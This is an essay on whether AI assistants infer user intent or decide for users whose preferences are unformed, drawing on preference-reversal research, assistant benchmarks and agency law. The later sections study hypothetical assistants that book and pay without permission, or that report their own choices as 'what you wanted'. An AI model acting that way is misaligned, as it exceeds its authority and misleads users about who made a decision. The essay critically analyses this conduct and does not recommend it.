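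Anthropic warns against both mistakes in Claude's constitution. It asks Claude to attend to a user's *background desiderata*, the implicit standards and preferences that a response should meet even if the user wouldn't mention them when asked about her goals. For example, someone who wants help with a program probably doesn't want it rewritten in another language. "Standards" fits the norm account and "preferences" fits the belief account, and Anthropic doesn't choose between them. It also tells Claude not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

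These are Anthropic's aims for the model, so they don't show how Claude behaves. Testing an assistant on two versions of the dinner request would be more informative. In the first, the assistant knows the father uses a walking frame, so it should turn down the upstairs dining room. In the second, the father spends his weekends hill-walking. If the assistant still turns the room down, it is avoiding stairs for everyone, and the daughter may never hear about the best restaurant in town.

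## Assistants for users who have not yet formed a preference

Before it books a room, an assistant can find out whether the father climbs stairs, because he either does or doesn't, but it can't find out in the same way whether the daughter wants a quiet supper or a noisy party if she has no preference yet. She may well answer if it asks, but psychologists have found that people's answers to such questions can depend on how somebody asks.

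### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets like this one:

- a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1
- a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should ask more for that ticket. But 127 of the students asked more for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

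Sixty-five per cent of the participants never described a preference as "slight", so they weren't just indifferent. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet differently from how they choose between two. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and lower it to allow for the odds, often not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds matter more. Real money reduced the effect, but 14 students who played the bets for cash still reversed in more than half of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet.

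Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reports a later version of the experiment at a Las Vegas casino, where 87 per cent of the gamblers who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. This inconsistency can cost them money. Suppose a gambler prices the riskier bet at $7 and the safer one at $4, but would rather play the safer one. Someone could sell him the riskier bet for $7, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $4. The gambler would have lost $3 and own neither bet, and the other person could repeat the trades.

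People also reverse their preferences about things other than gambling. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but to put a higher price on the computer, and 41 per cent of them reversed in this way.

Slovic concludes that people construct many of their preferences when somebody asks, particularly about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. He compares these preferences to the third umpire's pitches in an old baseball story. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." *Beyond expert users* cites Baruch Fischhoff and James Bettman for much the same view.

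The bets alone don't show that much. The gamblers presumably all preferred more money to less and better odds to worse, but they hadn't settled how much of one to give up for the other. It is also possible that people's choices reveal what they really prefer and that they are just bad at setting prices. In a 1990 study, nearly two-thirds of the reversals came from people who overpriced the riskier bet, asking more for it than an amount of cash they chose over it. Slovic and his co-authors replied that "overpricing" only describes the mismatch between price and choice and doesn't make the choice the true preference.

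### Practice and preference

Economists were the main sceptics. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as far as economics was concerned. They offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions in case psychologists made people behave oddly, but the reversals remained. Later researchers eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

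This suggests that people may have stable preferences but need practice to act on them. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, point out that the same evidence fits a "shaping" hypothesis, in which people adjust their preferences to the prices they see. Under both explanations, people would become more consistent with experience.

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that people's preferences may not stay consistent as they gain experience. In repeated auctions, people tended to lower their bids after a bad result but showed little tendency to follow earlier market prices. Some experience removed the usual reversal, in which people choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher. With more experience, people began to do the opposite, choosing the riskier bet and pricing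 the safer one higher. It would be hard to say when in the auctions they had learned what they preferred.

The daughter will organise her father's seventieth birthday only once, so she can't hold several suppers and several parties to see which she keeps choosing. If preferences need experience to become stable, an assistant will often be helping people who don't have enough of it.

### Questions, examples and explanations

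In *Beyond expert users*, three researchers at Stanford describe CoPref, a model of how someone forms preferences while talking to an assistant. At each turn, the user has a *preference state*, the set of features she has a view on. It starts nearly empty, and the assistant's actions determine what she can add to it.

The model uses a distinction from the economics of information. In the 1970s, researchers in that field sorted product features by what a buyer needs to judge them. An assistant can simply ask the user about a *search feature*, such as price or size. It has to show her some examples of an *experience feature* before she has a view on it. It has to explain a *credence feature*, because she doesn't yet know enough to care about it. For example, few people have a view on viscose and lyocell until they learn how the fabrics differ.

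The daughter could say at once how much she wants to spend per head. She might need to stand in two or three rooms before she knew how much noise she would put up with. If one restaurant charges a hire fee and another requires a minimum bill, she may have no preference between them until someone explains what each would cost her if six guests cancelled.

To test the model, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. The agent asked about ten features, one at a time. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation, and those who asked for help then got another chance to answer. Nobody answered all ten questions without help. Participants stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after reading an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an assistant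 can't rely on a fixed list of difficult features.

The study is small, and it counted any written answer as a preference. Some people probably wrote something because the agent had asked them twice. Still, every participant preferred help before answering at least once, which is a good reason not to assume that every detail missing from a request is something the user is holding back.

### Finding an item the user can't describe

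The researchers then built a shopping benchmark, CoShop, with simulated users who follow these rules. It covers clothes, films and books, with 100 users for each. They based each user on a real customer's records, and the item to find is the last one that customer bought or rated highly. A language model plays the user, who starts out aware of only a few of the preferences the item would satisfy, about four out of 37 for clothes.

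The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue more thoroughly and recommends five items. The user picks one using only the preferences she has formed by then. An agent can therefore recommend the right coat and still fail, because the user has not formed the preferences she needs to tell it from the other four.

The table gives the percentage of users who ended up with the right item, and the average share of their preferences that they had formed by the end of the conversation.

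| Model | Clothes | Films | Books | Preferences formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42 | 46 | 20 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 35 | 11 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 15 | 1 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 23 | 8 | 29 |

The stronger models did much better when users already knew their preferences, so searching wasn't their main problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time on average when it was given all the user's preferences at the start, compared with 27.6 per cent when it worked with users who were still forming them. GPT-5.2 averaged 57 per cent with users who could answer any question and 27.7 per cent with users who sometimes needed examples or explanations.

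GPT-4.1-mini, a small and older model, did best on average. It used all five turns, and its users formed the most preferences. GPT-5.2 ended 37 per cent of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm things they had already said. None of the models explained technical features unprompted, so their users never formed the preferences that depended on an explanation.

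When the models showed items, they often described them in terms the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions with full ones, its average success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. Giving it the user's past ratings didn't help, even though the researchers had used that sort of record to decide which features each user would find difficult.

This last detail is also a weakness of the benchmark. A feature counts as easy if the customer chose it unusually often in the past, and as needing an explanation if it is rare in the catalogue or the customer tended to avoid it. As a result, all the simulated clothes shoppers have to see an example before they know whether they want something waterproof, and all the readers need an explanation before they have a view on the author. Real people can usually answer both questions, so some of the drop from 94.3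 per cent comes from simulated users being less able to say what they want. The models are also older than those tested on TiGanEval, and newer ones may do better. The finding that fuller descriptions help seems more likely to last than the scores.

### From an animal to a cat

CoShop tests assistants, while Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, try to train them. They give the example of someone who asks for an essay in a "unique tone" but can't say which tone he wants. He finds one draft too emotional and the next too distant, and realises only after several more attempts that he wants it personal but restrained.

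The simulated user has a tree of requirements that run from vague to specific. To build the tree, a language model lists what is particular about a finished piece of work, such as a story. It then makes each item more general, step by step, and arranges the results so that the general requirements branch into specific ones. A branch might run from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat".

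At turn *t*, the user is aware of a set of requirements, *I*ₜ. The next ones she could become aware of, *R*(*I*ₜ), are those directly below them in the tree. After the assistant's response *r*ₜ, the set grows like this:

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {*i* ∈ *R*(*I*ₜ) : *φ*(*r*ₜ, *i*) = 1}

Here *φ* is 1 if the assistant asks specifically about requirement *i* or shows the user something that satisfies it, and 0 otherwise. In words, the user keeps the requirements she already had and adds any that the response brought to her attention.

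Suppose a user asks for a poem with an animal in it, and the assistant writes one about a dog. Reading it, she realises that she wants the poem to be about a pet. She doesn't yet know that she wants a cat, so she can only say, "maybe another type of pet?" If the assistant replies, "What type of pet?", she can't answer and is no closer to knowing. If it offers her a cat, a hamster and a parrot, she recognises that she wants the cat.

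She can also discover that she wants a cat through near misses, which are related but wrong options. Each requirement has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each near miss counts for 0.25. If the threshold for "cat" is 0.6, the dog lowers it to 0.35. A hamster and a parrot together then count for 0.5, which is enough to move "cat" from undiscovered to *emerging*. She can now hint at a smaller, more domestic animal, and further near misses could lead her to discover the cat itself.

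The assistant's reward for each response is the number of new requirements minus a penalty for length:

reward = (|*I*ₜ₊₁| − |*I*ₜ|) − min(0.001 × max(0, *n* − 250), 1)

The length *n* is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Most of the training used these settings. A 650-token reply that reveals two requirements scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, while the question "What type of pet?" scores 0. Since the penalty never exceeds 1, a reply that reveals a requirement never scores lower than one that reveals nothing, however long it is.

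Kim and colleagues used this to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on creative writing, technical writing and drawing. The best trained version of Llama scored 42.4 for discovery in creative writing, against 38.2 for the best alternative, an improvement of 11 per cent but only about four points on a scale of 100. It gained nothing in technical writing. The trained models also tended to write less, and they kept their advantage when other language models played the user.

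Telling Llama to help simulated users discover what they wanted made it perform worse, because it mostly asked questions they couldn't answer. The simulator's rules nearly guarantee that result, so it is weak evidence of how often real people can't answer such questions.

In a test with real people, 75 participants wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. The share who rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10 was 84 per cent with the trained model, 80 per cent with the ordinary one and 72 per cent with the ordinary one plus instructions to support discovery. If the groups were equal in size, these are 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so only one more person gave a high rating to the trained model than to the ordinary one. The trained model did reach high ratings sooner, by the third turn. Some participants felt that it "anticipated what I was thinking",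 while others found its options overwhelming.

### Knowing it when you see it

A writer who feels that the model anticipated her may have had the preference already or formed it on the spot, like Boehm's users with their screen layouts. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes both cases. In its writing tool, a model produces many versions of a text. The tool then finds the main ways their style varies and turns these into sliders for qualities such as warmth. The 16 people who tried it found the sliders useful, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes. For some, a slider named something they had vaguely wanted, while others said they couldn't have named the quality beforehand.

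This is good evidence that people can use a preference they couldn't have stated. It doesn't show how many of them had that preference before they saw the slider, since seeing a control marked "warmth" may make someone start to wonder whether her e-mail is cold.

Questions can have some of the same effect if they give the user something definite to react to. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe the social media feed they would like. A language model then interviewed some of them, suggesting directions, giving examples and bringing up cases they might have missed, such as how much sarcasm belongs in a feed of light-hearted posts. Others got similar instructions but had to improve their descriptions themselves.

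Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed produced after the interview to the one based on their own description, 29 per cent preferred the one based on their own description, and the rest were neutral. Without an interviewer, opinion was almost evenly split. The interviews helped most when the first description had left out what was particular to that person. But more than a quarter liked their feed less afterwards, so an interview can also lead people to ask for things they turn out not to want.

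Popowski and colleagues suggest that people sometimes ask for "funny posts" because it is the first phrase that comes to mind, not because they have decided that is what they want. The same could be true of the daughter's answer, "something nice". An assistant that records "nice" as her preference has learned very little about the evening.

### A hidden answer that never changes

CoPref and DiscoverLLM simplify their simulated users, who never lose a preference once they have it and who have a fixed answer from the beginning, even though they can't see it. In CoShop the answer is the item the real customer bought, and in DiscoverLLM it is the finished story at the bottom of the tree.

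Kim and colleagues checked the assumption that preferences only accumulate. They found a real change of mind in just four of 75 conversations, for example from free verse to rhyme. But the sessions took about 15 minutes on average, and the participants were strangers paid £3 to write on a set topic. Simon et al. (2008) give a reason to expect less stability over a longer period. In their experiments, people's preferences changed while they were making a decision, and the changes had disappeared a week later, or within 15 minutes in one experiment. They conclude that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and needn't keep them for the next one.

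The daughter may still keep the panelled room she has booked, since plans are meant to be stable. But an assistant should hesitate to save "prefers small rooms" and apply it to her mother's party in June.

The fixed answer is the more serious problem. *Beyond expert users* says that its users construct their preferences, but the right coat exists before the conversation starts, so they actually become aware of their preferences. Kim and colleagues are more careful and say they model discovery rather than construction. In their simulator, an assistant can only bring up things the user is already disposed to want. They acknowledge that real users may form their wishes entirely during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over them.

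Suppose an assistant shows the daughter only function rooms. A simulated daughter whose hidden answer is the supper would keep objecting. The real daughter is still working out what the evening is for, so she might come to like the hall after a few photographs and book it. Training only on simulated users with fixed hidden answers would include no cases where the assistant persuades someone to choose the wrong party.

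Slovic and two colleagues faced a similar problem in surveys that ask people what a wetland or clean air is worth to them. They argued that survey designers should work more like architects, who help people build a value they can defend, than like archaeologists, who uncover one. The philosopher Douglas MacLean applied the idea to medicine. He argued that if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to shape those preferences and has to do so consciously, without dominating the patient. He offered no simple rules for this.

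Researchers could at least measure how much an assistant influences these users' choices. They could recruit people who have a real event to plan but no firm idea of what they want, and have an assistant show half of them small rooms first and the other half halls first. If people mostly choose whichever they saw first, the assistant's choice of order is deciding part of the event. The researchers could also ask them again after a week, before anyone has paid a deposit.

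## Whether filling in an undecided part is inferring an intention

If the daughter would book whichever kind of room she saw first, an assistant that books one for her can hardly claim to have worked out which kind she wanted. People would still usually call this "inferring her intent". The argument against that description has four steps:

1. To infer what someone intends is to estimate something that is already true of her.
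2. For some gaps in a request, nothing of that kind is true yet.
3. To finish the job, the assistant still has to put something in the gap.
4. So for those gaps, the assistant decides or proposes something and doesn't infer it.

The first step follows from how we use the word "infer." A doctor who infers from an X-ray that a bone is broken is estimating something that was true before she looked. A pollster can forecast in March who will win an election in May, but he can't infer how people voted, because they haven't voted yet.

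*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives an invented but familiar example of the second step. A manager asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account before Friday, and the colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager says that this isn't what was needed but can't say what was. The request then becomes a call to the client, and later a short summary for a meeting. Better wording would not have helped at the start, because "there was not yet a message to word". The second step holds even if this manager knew all along and couldn't express it, because it requires only that some gaps are undecided, and nobody thinks the daughter secretly prefers one of two equal tables.

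The third step applies only if the job has to be finished now. An assistant can leave some gaps open, but any room it books will be either quiet or noisy. It is making a proposal if it shows her two rooms and waits, but it has decided once it pays the deposit on one of them.

### What there is to infer

The guest list fits the usual description. The daughter has decided who should come, her e-mails contain evidence of it, and an assistant that leaves out her aunt is wrong about what she decided.

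The deposit also calls for inference, but about the restaurant. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) says that an underspecified request lacks "information about the case, not the user's intent". That is true of the deposit, but too broad for incomplete requests in general, since the guest list is missing too.

Avoiding the stairs involves an inference about the daughter only if her tacit assumption was one of her beliefs, rather than just a standard any competent organiser would meet.

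An assistant could also correctly infer that she is indifferent about the tables, has put off the menu and has no view yet on the sort of evening she wants, and still have no answer for any of the three. The menu is the clearest case, because she intends to wait before choosing it. If the assistant orders the lamb and calls this inferring her intent, it goes against the only intention she had about the menu.

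Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions in *How Systems Treat Intent*, a review of 198 papers on AI systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. They sort gaps by what each system's design assumes about the user. In an *underexpressed* gap, she has a specific answer that she hasn't conveyed. In an *underconstrained* gap, any reasonable answer would satisfy her. In an *indeterminate* gap, she cares about the answer but will form her view only when she sees some alternatives.

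These match the guest list, the table and the evening quite well, but the menu is harder to classify. Ram and colleagues also describe underconstrained gaps as ones that users left open "whether deliberately or without considering it", which would include the menu. In one of their examples, Sonora, a tool for building 3D soundscapes, fills in details such as a sound's volume with defaults that the user can change. A default is fine for the volume of birdsong, but a default menu would ignore the daughter's reason for waiting.

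Underconstrained and indeterminate gaps made up a large part of what Ram and colleagues reviewed, but they found that systems tend to settle on a single interpretation and act on it, and that almost none distinguish a tentative idea from a firm commitment. They also say of systems that offer the user a set of candidates, "A different candidate set would have produced a different intent." If so, the intent did not exist before the system offered the candidates, and the system could not have inferred it.

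The review classifies designs from their published descriptions, so it shows what designers assume about users, not how often users are undecided. It also covers only open-ended work, where users are probably undecided more often than when they book a train.

One could defend the usual phrase using Ram and colleagues' terminology. They use "intent" for the condition that a user's desire or intention places on the result, so an intent needn't involve any commitment. They even allow for "system-authored" intents. An engineer can reasonably use the word this way, but a system that wrote the condition itself hasn't inferred it.

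### What she would have chosen

The daughter may already be disposed to choose the supper if someone asks her, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. That disposition would be a present fact about her, and an assistant might infer it from ten years of e-mails even if she had never thought about the question.

This reply to the argument works only if she would give the same answer however the assistant asked. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a cafeteria whose customers tend to choose whatever is displayed most prominently. One customer, Joe, would take the cake or the fruit, whichever was at the front. A director who wanted to give Joe what he really preferred would find that he was disposed to choose differently under each layout. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made the example well known, wrote that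 the true preferences of such customers "do not formally exist".

Infante and colleagues also describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Their median valuation was $7.12, although both groups could go home with the same things. An assistant trying to infer what the mug was worth to a student would have good evidence for two different answers.

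Asking what Joe would choose with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control may not reveal a fixed preference. Infante and colleagues imagine a SuperReasoner with these abilities. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he still feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front. If his reasons don't settle the matter, he makes no mistake by following that inclination, so his choice can depend on the layout too. He could adopt a fixed preference for consistency, but he would be making it up, and it would exist in Joe only "in the most tenuous sense".

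*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the attempt to reconstruct people's preferences. It argues that we needn't imagine a perfect reasoner inside Joe if we think of rationality as structural, meaning roughly that a person's attitudes fit together. That may answer the complaint about bad psychology. It is less clear that it would help an assistant, because consistency requires Joe to stop letting the layout determine his choice, but he could do that by settling on either cake or fruit.

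Doctors and relatives face the same problem when they have to decide for a patient who can't. Under the *substituted judgment standard*, they should make the decision the patient would have made if competent. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, object that the standard doesn't specify how competent to imagine the patient, or what else to assume about the patient's outlook and circumstances. An assistant that tried to work out what the daughter would have chosen would likewise have to specify when she would be choosing and which stories about her father she would have heard by then.

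Some dispositions don't vary like this. Infante and colleagues accept that people prefer to pay less for exactly the same electricity, so someone who picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake. The daughter would presumably turn down a nightclub for her father's birthday whatever order she saw the venues in. When her answer is that stable, it's fair to say the assistant has inferred a preference. It still hasn't inferred an intention, because she hasn't decided anything and nobody has made plans that rely on a decision. To infer a preference between the supper and the party, the assistant would need evidence that her answer didn't depend on how it presented them, and it will rarely have that evidence.

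### The aim behind the request

An assistant can often infer a user's broader goal. The daughter wants her father to enjoy his birthday among people who like him, so the assistant can work out that she wouldn't want a restaurant with shared benches and a ninety-minute limit, even if she has never considered one.

This is a good reply to the objection that an assistant with an incomplete request is just making things up. If it starts with forty restaurants, it can rule out thirty-eight by inference from her aim, her budget and her father's walking frame. But the remaining two may suit different kinds of evening, and her aim allows both, because she hasn't yet specified what a good birthday would consist of. The assistant can't choose between them by inferring the same aim again.

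The assistant therefore inferred what she wanted and chose one way of providing it. Saying "Based on what you wanted, I booked the Bell" combines the two and makes the choice of the Bell sound as well supported as the earlier steps, when it is the step she is most likely to want to change.

### A bet on what she would like

Engineers reply that an assistant can assign probabilities to how much the user would value each outcome and choose the outcome with the highest expected value, without supposing that she has decided anything.

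Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the daughter would rate the supper 9 out of 10 and the party 4, and a 40 per cent chance that her ratings would be the other way round. The expected ratings are:

supper: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.0

party: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0

So it books the supper. This seems a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but we need to know what the 60 per cent is a probability of.

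It could be the probability that she already has one set of ratings and not the other. This is reasonable when there is a complete answer to recover, as in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, which measures success by how much of a full specification the assistant ends up with. But for an evening she has never thought about, it assumes that she already has ratings, which is the point in dispute. A coin that has landed under a cup and a coin that nobody has tossed both have a 50 per cent chance of heads, but looking under the cup helps only with the first. Similarly, reading more of her e-mails should make the assistant surer about the guest list, but may never settle what sort of evening it should be.

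The 60 per cent could instead be a forecast of how she will rate the evening on the 15th. She will have an opinion by then, so the forecast can be right or wrong. But it predicts her satisfaction, and she may be delighted with something she never intended. The forecast also depends on what the assistant does in the meantime. If she would choose the supper 80 per cent of the time after seeing small rooms first, and 30 per cent of the time after seeing halls first, the probability that she "wants the supper" has no single value for the assistant to discover.

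The calculation is still useful, because an assistant that has to choose should consider what she is likely to enjoy. But then it is a method for deciding well, which fits the argument that the assistant is making a decision.

Probabilities also don't measure how committed she is. Ram and colleagues point out that a system can be very confident about an intention that the user is only exploring. They suggest that a likely but tentative intention might call for a preview, while a firm commitment may justify going ahead. If the daughter says, "I'm leaning towards the party", the assistant can be almost certain which option she prefers, but that doesn't give it a reason to pay for the hall.

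### Two equal tables

In the case of the two tables, objecting to the word "infer" can seem pedantic, and mostly it is. The daughter loses nothing if the assistant says it inferred that she wanted the table on the left, and she doesn't need the philosophical distinction explained when she is booking a restaurant.

It can matter if the assistant remembers the booking, though. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) instructs a model to fill in missing details from earlier conversations, and to assume that the user prefers a value she has often chosen. This rule is reasonable when she made the choices herself. But if the assistant picks the left-hand table three times and records each one as her choice, it will seem to have evidence of a preference she never had. It might then pay £20 extra for the left-hand table at her mother's birthday.

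The assistant can also be wrong that she is indifferent. That would be a mistake of inference, because whether she minds is a fact about her. But even if she is indifferent, the assistant has still picked the table itself.

### Wrong or unauthorised

Suppose the assistant is allowed to send the invitations, and it concludes from the daughter's e-mails that she wants her old neighbour to come. In fact, she had decided not to invite the neighbour. The assistant had permission to act, but it was wrong about what she wanted.

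Suppose the assistant books and pays for the quiet supper without asking, though she had not left that choice to it, and everyone has a lovely time. The assistant wasn't mistaken about her view, since she had none, and it may have chosen as well as anyone could. She can still object that the choice wasn't the assistant's to make.

A choice can also be both wrong and unauthorised, as when the assistant misreads a joke about the estranged uncle and invites him. The two problems still have different remedies. More evidence or a better model might have prevented the mistake about the neighbour, but the assistant would still have needed the user's permission to choose the supper, which she could have given in a sentence.

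Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, give reasons to doubt that a good enough prediction of someone's choice makes their permission unnecessary. They list familiar reasons for letting people make their own choices, such as that it feels good and that it helps children become independent. These reasons mostly don't apply to a choice that someone merely would have made. A person in a permanent vegetative state, for example, can't enjoy having a decision respected. Broström and Johansson are writing about patients who can't decide for themselves, for whom a guess may be the best anyone can do. The daughter can decide, and she has her phone with her, so there is even less excuse for predicting her choice instead of asking her.

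*MAESTRO*, the cinema-booking assistant, likewise has to suggest the best match and wait for the user to confirm it, no matter how well it has inferred her preferences.

### Testing against a hidden answer

If assistants only inferred what users wanted, testing them would be fairly simple. A researcher could write down the answer, hide it from the assistant and see whether it found the answer.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the game of Twenty Questions, with the user's preference as the hidden object. One language model plays a user with "fixed latent preferences". The assistant being tested can ask it up to ten questions, and another model judges whether the assistant's recommendations satisfy all the hidden preferences. With three hidden preferences, the four assistants succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on medical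 questions but only 20 to 50 per cent on shopping.

One of their examples shows a limit of this design. A user wants restaurants in Mumbai, and the only preference on his hidden list is that he avoids spicy food. When GPT-4o-mini asks what cuisine he likes most, he says he especially likes Indian, Italian and Chinese food. When Qwen2.5 asks about cuisine and then about regions of India, he says he is curious about the food of Maharashtra. Neither answer is on the list, so the model playing the user presumably made them up in response to the questions. This is a little awkward for a test of fixed preferences, though it isn't evidence about real diners. The judge checks only whether the food is mild, so an assistant gets no credit for how it handles preferences that aren't on the list.

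Other benchmarks share the assumption in *Beyond expert users* that the user's answer exists before the conversation starts. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), which tests travel assistants, defines implicit preferences as those the user knows but the assistant can't observe. In *AcCoRD*, some of the simulated users' preferences come with the instruction "only reveal if mentioned".

These are reasonable ways to test whether an assistant can find out about a guest list, but they would be unfair for the question of what sort of evening to have. If the hidden answer were the supper, an assistant would fail even if it helped the daughter think it over and settle happily on the party.

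Something similar has happened in software testing. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems from a popular coding benchmark. In 35.5 per cent of them, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, so the share in the whole benchmark may be lower. But the audit shows that a test can reject a good answer for differing from the expected one, even when the program has a definite job to do.

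When a user hasn't decided how to spend an evening, a fairer test would check whether the assistant noticed that the choice was open and offered really different options. This test would be harder to run than comparing a booking with a hidden answer, and no single result would be correct for everyone.

### "You wanted" or "I chose"

The description also affects what the assistant should tell the user afterwards. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studied AI agents that search for information and write reports on it. The agents usually didn't notice when a question lacked important details. When they did, they tended to state an assumption and carry on instead of asking. In three of the four conditions, these answers lost more quality than those where the agent hadn't noticed the gap, possibly because agents notice only the more serious gaps.

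Stating an assumption lets the user see it, but "I assumed you wanted a quiet evening" could mean that the assistant was guessing what she had decided or that it had decided for her. She may try to remember what she wanted if she takes it as a guess, but if she knows that the assistant chose, she can consider whether she likes the choice.

Over time, people can also come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea, which Ram and colleagues call an *induced* intent. They found that systems seldom record who contributed which part. One exception is CoExploreDS, a design tool that marks whether the user or the system filled in each part. Without such a record, the daughter might tell her mother in June that she had always wanted something quiet, and the assistant's notes would not show that the assistant had suggested it.

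*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes having a model list up to five interpretations of a question and answer each, so that it doesn't commit to one too early. This works well when the answers are short and the user meant one of the interpretations. If she hadn't decided, the assistant should call them options instead, since none of them is what she meant. The method also doesn't work when the assistant has to act on a single choice, such as which restaurant to book.

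For the dinner, an accurate report might read: "I invited the people you listed in your e-mail to your aunt. The restaurant needed a deposit by Friday, so I paid it. You said you didn't mind about the table, so I picked the one on the left. I've left the menu until you know the numbers. You hadn't said what sort of evening you wanted, and I chose a quiet one. You can change that until Thursday."

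## Choices a person hands over and choices a person keeps

The daughter might answer that report with "Perfect, thank you" or with "Who said you could decide that?" Both replies fit what she had told the assistant, because her silence about the sort of evening could mean either "you choose" or that she hadn't got to that question yet and expected to hear about it when it came up.

Some of the other things she left unsaid are easier to interpret. She didn't say which restaurant to ring first, and hardly anyone would expect her to. She didn't mention the uncle either, but few people would take that as permission to invite him. The wording of the request doesn't distinguish these two omissions, so the assistant needs some other basis for telling them apart. Lawyers have worked on a version of this problem for centuries, because people have long hired others to act for them and given them incomplete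 instructions.

### What an agent may do without asking

In law, an *agent* is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the *principal*, and under that person's control. The standard American summary of the rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, although it isn't a statute.

Under Section 2.01 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has *actual authority* if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that she wishes him to act that way. Open Casebook's teaching text *Actual Authority* has students check whether the belief is reasonable and whether it rests on the principal's own words or conduct. A cousin's assurance that the daughter would love a string quartet therefore doesn't authorise anyone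 to hire one, even if the cousin is right.

Section 2.02 covers what the principal did not specify. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) explains that an agent may also do whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, even though nobody mentioned it. Likewise, the daughter's assistant may ring restaurants and compare menus.

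Under the same section, an agent who knows what the principal means by an instruction has to go by that meaning. If he doesn't know, he should read it as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context and his duty of loyalty to her. For example, if the daughter's family has always used "a small dinner" to mean twenty people, and the assistant knows this, booking for eight would be unreasonable.

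The casebook illustrates the limits of an agent's authority with Adam, whom Paul engages to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase agreement, but if the seller, who bullied Paul at school, has added a clause that sends any claim about the bullying to arbitration, Adam has no authority to agree to it. Giving up a trial over an unrelated matter isn't part of buying books. In a 2018 case, a court held that a lawyer engaged for tax and estate planning had acted without authority in signing an arbitration agreement included in a hospital admission form. An assistant could easily make the same mistake by ticking every box on a restaurant's booking page, including one that lets the restaurant use photographs of the guests in its advertising.

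Two English cases help show when an agent should check first. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar through agents in Mauritius, adding that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. They sent about 400 tons, and he refused it. The House of Lords found the order ambiguous and decided for the agents, who had acted in good faith on a reasonable reading. Lord Justice Robert Goff qualified this in a 1983 banking case, saying that when the ambiguity is obvious from the instructions themselves, it may well be right for the agent to have them clarified before acting, if time permits, especially with modern communications.

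An assistant can message the user in a second, so it can rarely justify deciding alone on the grounds that asking would take too long, as agents in Mauritius could in the age of sail. But the user has to stop and read each message, so the assistant can't ask about everything.

Authority can also end without anyone cancelling it. Under the Restatement, it ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the father goes into hospital on the 12th, the assistant shouldn't keep paying for flowers just because no one has cancelled the instruction.

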